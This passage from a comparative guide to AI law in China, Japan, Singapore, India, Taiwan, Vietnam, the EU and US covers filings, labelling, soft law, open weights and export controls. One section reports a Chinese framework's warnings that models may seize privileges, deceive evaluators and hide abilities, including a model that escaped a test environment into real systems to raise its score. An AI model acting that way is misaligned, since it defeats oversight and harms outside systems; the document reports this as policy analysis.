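The lighter route also gives Chinese companies a reason to build on domestic models. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the February 2024 document that preceded the national standard, limited service providers to filed models when they used a third party's foundation model. An app that sends its users' questions to an unfiled American model abroad cannot use the lighter route.

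### Labels, app stores and penalties

Since September 2025, providers have had to label what their services generate. The rules call for a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. They also require a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, such as realistic synthetic speech. Much AI output in China therefore needs both labels, whereas South Korea usually accepts either.

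App stores have to check whether an app offers generative AI. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations for such apps. A foreign developer may therefore first encounter the Chinese rules on Apple's page.

The authorities enforce these rules. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September a campaign against AI abuses had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. Its targets included fake news, impersonation and content harmful to children. The campaign was not aimed at dangerous capabilities in leading models, so its figures are weak evidence of how regulators treat them.

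Most penalties for violating the Interim Measures are set by other statutes. Where those statutes set no penalty, officials can order corrections and suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for especially serious failures to stop banned content. The Personal Information Protection Law penalizes only the misuse of personal data, but its fines can reach 5% of annual turnover, more than the EU's 3% for model providers.

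The amended Cybersecurity Law also mentions AI for the first time. It promises state support for research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats the clause as a policy signal that places no new binding duties on developers.

### What 2026 added

The main new rules cover particular uses and how companies run their research. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes two sets of rules that ministries issued in April.

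The first covers AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Since 15 July, providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they need parental consent for users under 14. They must also intervene when a user appears to be at high risk, such as of suicide. The final text excludes ordinary tutoring and office tools, which the draft could have covered.

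The ethics rules require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The rules apply directly to research, which the Interim Measures exempt, so they matter even to a developer that never opens its model to the public. It is uncertain how many problems reviewers will catch, because the supporting standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills were still to come.

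In July China also released a draft standard for grading the security risks of AI applications, which China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) covers. It too differs from a compute tier because it grades applications rather than models.

Under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A developer whose agent can send payments should therefore keep better test records than one whose chatbot only answers questions.

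### Where weapons, cyberattack and loss of control come in

The standard's list of 31 risks does not explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An answer explaining how to make nerve gas would probably count as endangering national security or as other illegal content. But the company does not have to assess whether its model could guide someone through the whole process, as the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

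The pass mark suits ordinary content better than extreme dangers. A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass the first test, whichever of the 31 risks they involve. That may be tolerable for clumsy stereotypes, but even one working recipe for a pathogen could be unacceptable.

China deals with these dangers mainly through guidance. Under the direction of the CAC, TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first edition already mentioned that AI could help malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second, in 2025, showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. That edition was not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and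 What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a possible preview of later standards and regulation.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current edition, warns that models may take system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face, a model broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve its score. The framework also describes agents that form the intention to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task.

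The framework grades risk by where a system is used, its level of intelligence and how widely it is used. Level of intelligence could in principle single out frontier models, but the framework gives no FLOP figure for it. TC260 calls for work towards agreed principles on catastrophic risks.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A developer that needs the CAC's clearance for its next service has a stronger reason to take the framework seriously than a company reading similar advice in a country with no filing system.

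Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, describes Chinese policy as layers that run from binding regulation to voluntary standards. For severe risks, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Does it bind? | What it requires on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Interim Measures and labelling rules | Yes | No specific tests for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control |
| Ethics review measures | Yes | Committee review of projects, with a second review for some high-risk ones |
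| National safety standard | Voluntary in form, but used for filing | Tests of content, plus basic checks for tampering and software flaws |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Recommends measures against autonomous attacks and loss of control |
| Company commitments | No | Depends on the company |

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, jointly promised to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them, part of a trend covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Some companies have since acted on specific risks. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

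No Chinese rule required Z.ai to wait. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that had promised such a delay in its published framework could face a penalty for breaking the promise. A Chinese company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no comparable penalty, unless the regulator finds another way to pressure the company.

### How this differs from the EU

In China, the provider waits for a filing number before releasing a model to the public, whereas the EU's AI Office does not approve models before release. If the CAC finds a serious fault, it can keep the service closed until the provider fixes the fault.

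The Chinese review also differs from the EU's in that officials look mainly at what the model writes, including its political content. EU law has no list of political opinions that a general-purpose model must avoid, and under the Code, providers assess what a determined attacker could do with the model's abilities. A model that refuses forbidden questions could pass the Chinese review and still need much stronger safeguards in the EU because it can find software flaws by itself.

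The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples falls just below the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, but offering it as a public chatbot in China requires the same filing as offering the trillion-parameter model. If the company keeps the trillion-parameter model in-house, the Interim Measures do not apply to it, though the EU can argue that its risk duties do.

### Three developers, three positions

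A foreign developer can rarely offer its usual website to mainland users. The CAC can have a service provided from abroad blocked if it breaks the rules, and foreign investors must comply with China's investment and licensing laws. The more practical choices are to stay out of the market, to supply a Chinese partner that files and runs the service, or to build a local product on a Chinese model that already has a filing number.

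A developer that offers its model through a partner will need to give the partner details of the training data for the safety assessment. Regulators can also demand explanations of the data and algorithms during an inspection. A developer that treats its data mix as a trade secret should decide what it is willing to disclose before it signs the contract, because refusing halfway through the filing could end the project.

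A Chinese developer selling in the EU still needs the EU's technical documentation, copyright policy, training summary and, in most cases, a representative, because a Chinese filing number doesn't count as proof of compliance. The developer can reuse some of its Chinese compliance work. Its data-source records can be used in the training summary, its practice of following robots.txt supports the copyright policy, and its metadata labels are a first step toward meeting the EU's rule on machine-readable marks.

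The 2,000 test questions are less useful. If the model is in the EU's upper tier, the developer has to do the systemic-risk assessment almost from scratch. It also has to check China's new AI export controls. Concordia AI, which covered the controls in *AI Safety in China* in October, does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

A company that uses a model only inside China and only for its own work has the fewest duties. It does not have to file or run the refusal tests. It should still put the project through ethics review where the April measures require it, and follow the general laws on network security and personal data. But internal use can gradually become public. If the company opens a popular internal coding assistant to outside software developers, even for a trial, it may be running an unfiled service, and preparing a filing after the fact takes months.

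### Stricter than the West, or looser?

The filing system is one argument for calling China the stricter regulator. Neither the American states nor the EU's AI Office make a developer wait for permission before launching a chatbot. China's rules have also applied since August 2023, two years before the EU's model duties, and they cover small companies as well as large ones. Since June 2026 the US has had something like an approval process for a few cyber-capable models, but China's applies far more widely and has a published legal basis.

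*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China should pass binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, and that Chinese frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI. China has no general requirement that developers publish a safety framework, assess the risks of internal use or protect model weights from theft. A developer could pass every test required before release without having measured whether its model can attack a power grid.

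Chinese officials may not see this as an oversight. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely soon. President Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically in relation to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share safety researchers' concern about misaligned models.

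The second reading is more convincing for frontier risk, and the first for everything that users see. China already has a filing system, which other countries would need to build from nothing. TC260 could add questions on weapons and cyberattacks to the filing standard, with a pass mark much higher than 90%, and the CAC could apply them to the next applicant without waiting for a new law. This would quickly cover public services, but not a model that escapes during testing or that a spy copies before launch, because the developer would not yet have filed anything.

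Closing that gap would probably take a rule aimed at developers. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, and the latest draft, from Nanjing University, would give developers, providers, deployers and users separate duties. Concordia AI reports that state media ran two articles in April opposing a single law as too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. That objection is weaker against a short law that requires developers to test for a few severe dangers and leaves the methods to technical standards, which can change without a new law.

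## Working with the lighter rules of Japan, Singapore, India, Taiwan and Vietnam

In December 2026, Japan, Singapore, India, Taiwan and Vietnam had no special legal category for frontier models, unlike South Korea. A company offering the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples therefore has the same duties in each of these countries as if it offered a much smaller model for the same use. Japan's government is drafting a bill that would change this.

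| Country | Is there a frontier category? | What must a developer do? | What if it does not? | How does the law treat open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No, but the planned bill would add one | Cooperate with government policy | Official guidance and possible publicity, but no fine | No special rule |
| Singapore | No | Nothing under the AI frameworks; general laws apply | No penalty under the frameworks | No special rule |
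| India | No | Nothing under the AI guidelines; label realistic synthetic media | A service can lose its protection from liability for users' content | No special rule; labelling falls on the service |
| Taiwan | No | Nothing directly under the basic act | No penalty under the act | No special rule |
| Vietnam | No; the tiers depend on a system's risk | Classify the system and meet the duties of its tier | Orders and fines | Duties fall mainly on whoever supplies or uses a system |

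### Japan's duty to cooperate

According to *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026), only one of the 28 articles in Japan's AI Promotion Act really addresses companies. Under Article 7, businesses should try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government measures. The article covers developers, sellers of AI products and companies that merely use a chatbot at work. The Act has no express rule on foreign companies, but the minister responsible told parliament in April 2025 that it covers those that do business with people in Japan, for instance by offering a service in Japanese.

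Article 16 of Japan's AI law largely determines what a company has to cooperate with. It tells the government to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance, advice or information. Officials cannot fine a company that ignores them, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that they may publicly disclose information about it. One Asia Lawyers mentions press reports that officials were considering naming companies in some cases.

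If Japanese officials ask a developer how its model came to help criminals write malicious software, the developer should answer, but it risks little beyond formal advice and bad publicity if it refuses. It could also cite a resolution that a parliamentary committee passed with the bill, which asks officials to respect trade secrets and not to demand excessive disclosure. Officials are in an even weaker position if nobody has been harmed yet. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports that members of a government working group have questioned whether Article 16 lets officials demand a report when there is only a danger of harm.

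### The plan, the guidelines and the safety institute

Japan relies mostly on soft law, meaning official guidance without legal force. Its AI Basic Plan directs ministries rather than companies. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and a second in July 2026, and expects to revise it every year for now.

Two sets of guidelines are more useful to a developer. In the first, issued under the Act in December 2025, the government asks companies to involve senior management in AI governance, explain within reasonable limits where their training data came from, assess criminal misuse, plan for breakdowns and talk to data owners. The second, the AI Business Guidelines, is a longer practical manual with checklists. Version 1.2, from March 2026, added the risks of AI agents and of AI in robots.

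A developer that has joined the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary international code for advanced AI, can reuse much of the work it did for the code. By December 2025, 24 organisations had used the code's public reporting system. The parliamentary resolution asked the government to count those reports toward any Japanese reporting duty.

Japan's AI Safety Institute develops evaluation methods, standards and guidance. The government set it up in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, according to the law firm MoFo. The institute has no power under the Act to make a developer hand over a model, so it needs a company's consent to test a model before release.

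### Did 2026 push Japan toward binding rules?

Japan has moved toward stricter rules, though no binding rule had passed by early December 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in July that the government would review the AI Act and strengthen the institute so that the state could evaluate advanced models (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). The working group first met on 28 October. A month later, a government panel outlined a bill with new duties and penalties (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026).

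The working group divided AI by capability and risks by type, and concluded that only some risks from AI above a certain level of capability needed new binding rules. These risks are mainly cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and serious disruption from unexpected behaviour by a model. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. The group had not set that level of capability by 18 November, and some members wanted to measure capabilities as well as training compute.

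日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes a group's draft outline for revising Japan's AI law. Companies offering the most capable AI services would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and then order them. The rules would cover foreign services once people in Japan used them to a certain extent. A company that only builds a covered service into its own product would probably not have these duties, because the supplier is better placed to make the model safe.

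A developer that neglected its safety measures would be punished only if it then refused to report or defied the government. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum penalty at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals. The 18 November outline did not include these figures, and they could change before the government submits the bill, which Faisal expects in the parliamentary session starting in January 2027. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in 100 million yen in about 17 minutes, so the prison term and the public naming of offenders, which Faisal also reports, would probably deter it more than the fine.

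Open-weight models are a difficult case because the outline is aimed at companies that provide a service using AI. A developer that publishes weights but runs no service in Japan might therefore fall outside it, while a company hosting those weights for Japanese users might be covered. Members of the working group pointed out that the host could not rely on a supplier's safety work if nobody knew who had trained the model. Google asked for the same safety standards for all companies, whether or not they publish weights.

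Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers. Google opposed any duties before release and wanted to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, warned that rules that did not cover foreign services would burden only domestic companies.

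The government still aims to make Japan an easy place to use AI. In November it began work on removing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

### Singapore's frameworks and tests

Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and its AI Verify Foundation published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024. Its nine parts include accountability, training data, incident reporting, security and independent testing. The framework recommends that developers disclose their safety measures in a standard form, much as food producers label ingredients. It has no compute threshold and no separate track for open weights.

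A second framework, from January 2026, advises companies to limit an AI agent's tools and access before deployment, name the people responsible for it, build in technical controls and tell users what the agent can do. For example, a company whose agent books travel might let it search freely but require a person to approve any payment above $500.

Singapore also offers free software for checking such claims. AI Verify tests AI systems against governance principles, while Project Moonshot runs benchmarks and adversarial tests on language models. Both are more useful for finding ordinary faults, such as leaking personal data, than for deciding whether a frontier model could help build a biological weapon. A developer that has completed a full EU risk assessment will learn little from them about extreme risks, but the results may reassure customers.

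Developers can ignore Singapore's AI frameworks without penalty, but the country's binding laws on personal data, online crime and election deepfakes still apply.

### India's guidelines and its rules on synthetic media

India's electronics and IT ministry released its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, including innovation over restraint. According to the guidelines, existing laws can handle many of the risks. The ministry proposed a governance group to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise it, and a database of AI incidents. The guidelines don't require developers to assess a frontier model or notify anyone before releasing it.

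The binding rules concern what a model produces. Amendments to India's internet rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover audio, images and video that AI has made or altered to look real. Services that let people create such material must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that help trace its origin. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. Platforms generally have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order.

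A service that breaks these rules can lose "safe harbour", which protects it from lawsuits over what its users post. For a platform with 100 million users, losing it could matter more than a fixed fine. The rules do not cover a chatbot's plain text or routine editing such as colour correction.

A website that runs an open-weight image model for the public has to label the images. Someone who runs the model at home can switch the labels off, and the developer cannot stop them. The labelling rules are therefore far easier to enforce on hosted services.

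### Taiwan's basic act

Taiwan's AI Basic Act sets principles for the government to follow in later rules, including human autonomy, privacy, security and accountability. It names the National Science and Technology Council as the lead authority and requires the digital ministry to develop a way of classifying AI risks that fits international practice. Other ministries can then write rules for their own fields.

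Taiwan's Act creates no licence, fine or reporting duty for a company that releases a model. It took effect in January 2026 and gives the government two years to review existing laws and propose changes, so the rules that matter to developers may arrive by early 2028. A company selling to Taiwanese hospitals or banks should watch the health and financial regulators more closely than the council.

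### Vietnam and the EU's risk tiers

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of the five countries' AI statutes with a general set of binding duties for companies. It took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts AI systems into three tiers:

- **High risk:** the system could seriously harm life, health, legal rights or national security.
- **Medium risk:** the system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content.
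- **Low risk:** everything else.

In Vietnam, providers classify their own systems and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before use if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems also need risk management, records, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a check against the legal requirements. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images and video in machine-readable form, whatever the system's risk tier.

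Systems already in use when the law took effect generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are in health care, education or finance. The authorities can have a dangerous system suspended. The law leaves the amounts of fines to government decrees.

Part of the EU's design transfers well to other countries, as Vietnam's tiers show. Vietnamese lawmakers adopted the idea of regulating AI by the risk of its use, with stricter duties before high-risk systems go into service. They simplified the design by dropping an earlier draft's fourth tier, for unacceptable risk, and listing prohibited acts separately. But the law has nothing like the EU's compute-based tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

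The same model can therefore fall into different tiers. The trillion-parameter model will probably be a medium-risk system if offered as a chatbot, while a diagnostic tool that a hospital supplier builds on the 8-billion-parameter model may be high-risk. This makes sense for protecting patients, but the law does not require anyone to test the larger model's ability to attack computer networks. The hospital supplier may also have to negotiate with the model's provider for technical information that EU law would entitle it to receive.

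### Does soft law adapt faster?

Supporters of soft law can cite its speed. Japan's cabinet replaced its first basic plan in less than seven months, partly because of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Singapore published advice on agents in the same month that South Korea put into effect its AI Basic Act, most of which was written before agents became common. Governments can also acknowledge uncertainty in a guideline and suggest several methods, whereas an early legal requirement may force companies to keep using a poor test.

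Officials can revise informal advice quickly, but companies may not change what they do in response, and without a reporting duty officials have trouble finding out. Informal advice can also be erratic. In March 2024 India's ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. Companies had to guess whether the first version was legally binding.

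Japan has now faced the harder problem of refusal. The working group's outline records that some companies did not cooperate when the government investigated under Article 16. The outline does not name the companies or the investigation, so outsiders cannot judge how much the refusal mattered. But the government gives it as the reason for wanting stronger powers, and that reason fits the test set by an earlier panel. In 2024 the panel said regulation should be limited to matters where voluntary action could not be expected (Jiji Press, 2024, *AI事業者協力へ法整備*).

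Soft law works best when a company gains by following it, for instance because customers want reliable products, and works badly when officials need information that would embarrass the company or delay a profitable launch. It is therefore sensible to leave testing methods to guidance but legally require companies to answer questions, report serious harm and obey orders to stop. Japan's bill largely follows this division.

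Its indirect penalties may be too weak for the worst cases. If a developer skips a safety test and publishes the weights of a dangerous model, an order issued the following week cannot retrieve the copies. Some members of the working group suggested emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety is at stake. A direct penalty for knowingly skipping a required test would fix much of this weakness without telling developers how to run the test.

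### How voluntary guidance can bind in practice

Governments can make guidance binding on suppliers by writing it into contracts to buy AI. A Japanese ministry could require a supplier to follow the AI Business Guidelines, report faults within 48 hours and allow an independent test. If the supplier failed to do so, the ministry could terminate the contract or claim damages. Before parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the AI Strategy Council (2025), in *中間とりまとめ 概要*, identified public procurement and industry-specific laws as ways to manage AI risks.

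Sector regulators can influence AI developers through the companies that buy their models. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions. A bank that expects its supervisor to ask how it tested a model will ask the developer for evidence, and may buy elsewhere if it gets none. The developer's legal duty comes from its contract with the bank, so this pressure largely doesn't apply to models that can be downloaded for free without a customer agreement.

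Guidance may also matter after an AI system causes harm. In April 2026, Japan's industry ministry published a guide on how existing civil liability rules apply in such cases. A court deciding whether a company was careless could consider what official guidelines recommended, even though breaking them is not itself unlawful. A developer that departs from a guideline therefore has good reason to record why.

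The developer needs only modest preparation to release a model in all five countries. It needs someone to handle enquiries from Japanese officials, labels that meet the rules in India and Vietnam, and a risk classification for each system it offers in Vietnam. It can reuse its EU test results for customers in Singapore. It should also start counting its users in Japan now, because the draft bill there would cover services based on both their capability and their use in the country.

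## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights changes many of the developer's duties and cannot be undone. Much of the law assumes that the developer still controls the model after release. If criminals misuse a hosted model, the developer can read its logs, close their accounts and tighten the filters the same day. With an open-weight model, the developer has no logs, and a corrected version helps only the users who choose to download it, so anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old version.

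Users can also remove the safeguards, because a little fine-tuning can reverse the post-training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises that open models benefit researchers and smaller companies, but warns that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

Most of the safety work therefore has to happen before publication. The developer should test what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned it for a harmful task, because its refusal rate is weak evidence of safety when users can retrain it. The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, or offer the model through an API for some months and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up.

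### The European exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source GPAI models from documenting them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, and from appointing a representative. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, since published weights reveal little about that data.

To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence can require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. It cannot limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences don't qualify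 because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must get permission. The guidelines allow narrow safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would seriously endanger the public, if the criteria are objective and don't discriminate.

A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or makes money from it in some less obvious ways, such as licensing it free to universities but not to companies, selling support that users need to run it, or giving access in exchange for personal data. The provider can still sell optional services, which should include consulting, if the model is free and fully usable without them.

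The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. One reason, given in the Act's preamble where it explains the notification duty, is that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open model is released. A provider in the upper tier must still assess and reduce the model's risks after publishing the weights, although it can no longer change the copies people are using.

If the Commission designates an open model as upper-tier a year after its release, the exemption ends and the provider needs documentation that it never had to write. An exempt developer whose model performs unusually well should therefore keep its training and test records.

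### No exception in the American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make no exception for open weights. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so a large developer that publishes the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs a transparency report on the day of release.

Such a developer should also check the promises in its safety framework. If the framework commits it to monitoring how people use "all deployed models", it will break that promise as soon as it publishes the weights. A separate chapter on open releases would avoid the problem. The laws also cover foreseeable risks, and a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals. It would therefore have trouble defending a risk assessment that tested only the model with its safeguards intact.

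CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argued that New York's original bill would be especially harmful to publicly shared models, because it would expose developers to lawsuits over uses they could not oversee. New York has since dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, which greatly weakens this objection. CCIA also complained that California's law is unclear about whether a developer's duties extend to versions that unrelated companies have substantially modified, and this remains unsettled in the law.

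### The reported federal exemption

After the White House briefed AI companies on its unpublished review framework on 4 August 2026, several news organisations, citing anonymous sources, reported an exemption for open models. Their wording differed:

| Report | Sources | Reported scope of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Three people familiar with the policy | Open-source and open-weight models |
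| Reuters | Two people familiar with the discussions | Open-weight models |
| The Wall Street Journal | People familiar with the matter | Open models made by US companies |
| Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter | Chinese developers' open-weight models |

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, Politico, 2026) and *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) both report an exemption for open models. The Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) could suggest that Chinese open models still face testing, but the Bloomberg report, as relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha, suggests that they do not. The accounts are consistent if the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities,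 as Ramkumar also reports. Every open model would then be exempt, wherever its developer is based.

An American developer can apparently publish a model's weights today without a federal test. The exemption is not in Executive Order 14409 itself, so officials can probably drop it without a new order. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the framework, reported that open models could face review later if their capabilities jumped. A developer whose model is very good at hacking would still be wise to ask officials first, given how quickly Commerce acted against Anthropic in June.

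The exemption fits a wider policy of promoting American open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the federal government to support them and left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. In August 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the government wanted to support the American open-source AI ecosystem, according to Guancha. Around the same time, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign. The split partly follows commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

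### Export controls and free speech

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Rozenshtein still considers weights the clearest fit for export-control powers.

American export rules generally do not apply to unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, including published model weights. The government therefore has its best chance to act before publication, for instance by sending the developer a letter that requires a licence. A developer could argue that such a letter violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and makes it especially hard for the government to stop a publication in advance.

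The best precedents for treating the publication of weights as protected speech come from lawsuits over the export licences that the US government required for encryption software in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

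Weights are harder to defend as speech because people download them mainly to run them, and nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. But researchers do study weights and publish altered versions to make a scientific point. Courts have allowed the government to regulate what software does even when they treat the code as speech, so a rule aimed at a model's ability to write malware would be more likely to be upheld than a general power to refuse publication.

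In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the status of weights is unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because Congress would not have to guess how the courts will rule. In June, Anthropic had none of the protections that the Supreme Court has required when officials license speech: the officials must decide quickly, go to court if they want to block something, and prove their case there.

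### China's support for open models, and its new export rules

Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Webster (2026) warns against treating this as unconditional approval in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and Xi's next point in the speech was about security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

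China's filing rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer that only posts weights for download does not seem to offer such a service, so the company that puts the model into a public chatbot has to file. This saves the leading Chinese developers little work, because most of them run their own chatbots and file for those.

Export rules matter more. In July, Chinese officials discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal is in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*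 (2026), and a ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua how it would apply:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Uses technology that is already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the developer reports it |
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
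| Installs a restricted model locally abroad | Counts as an export and needs a licence |
| Installs it on its own overseas cloud | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Exports a prohibited technology | Not allowed |

Unlike the American order against Anthropic, the draft would control transfers of the technology but not hosted access to it. It would also make open release easy.

China's proposed export controls, in the last row, could still stop an open release. The technologies it proposes to prohibit include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they also include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. A general coding model that can write and disguise malware by itself might fall under the first ban. The ministry says in its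 published answers to reporters that most entries have specific technical limits, so a developer would have to compare its model with the final wording.

Since 16 October, a Chinese company has had to register details of a listed technology with the ministry before transferring ownership abroad or licensing the technology for use there. These include the recipient, the country and the expected price, which suit a negotiated contract better than a free download by strangers. The requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect.

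Registration has not been a serious obstacle so far. MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, completed it within a week for both recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also registered and went ahead.

Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts warn stricter rules could be imminent as Chinese open models approach the frontier. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could prompt such rules, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state closely monitors the Chinese internet and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware. Z.ai decided to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 over hacking risks, which suggests that at least one company shares the concern about cyberattacks.

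### South Korea and the example models

South Korea's AI Basic Act has no exemption for open weights. The developer of a high-performance model has the same safety duties whether it publishes the model or hosts it, although safety incidents are much harder to detect on other people's machines. With smaller models, the duties to inform users and label output mainly affect the company running a service. A start-up in Seoul that builds an image app on a downloaded model therefore has to label the images.

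The table shows what happens if the developers of two of the earlier example models publish their weights.

| Regime | 37 billion active parameters, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 400 billion parameters, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Copyright policy and training summary only, if the licence qualifies | All GPAI duties, including notification and systemic-risk assessment |
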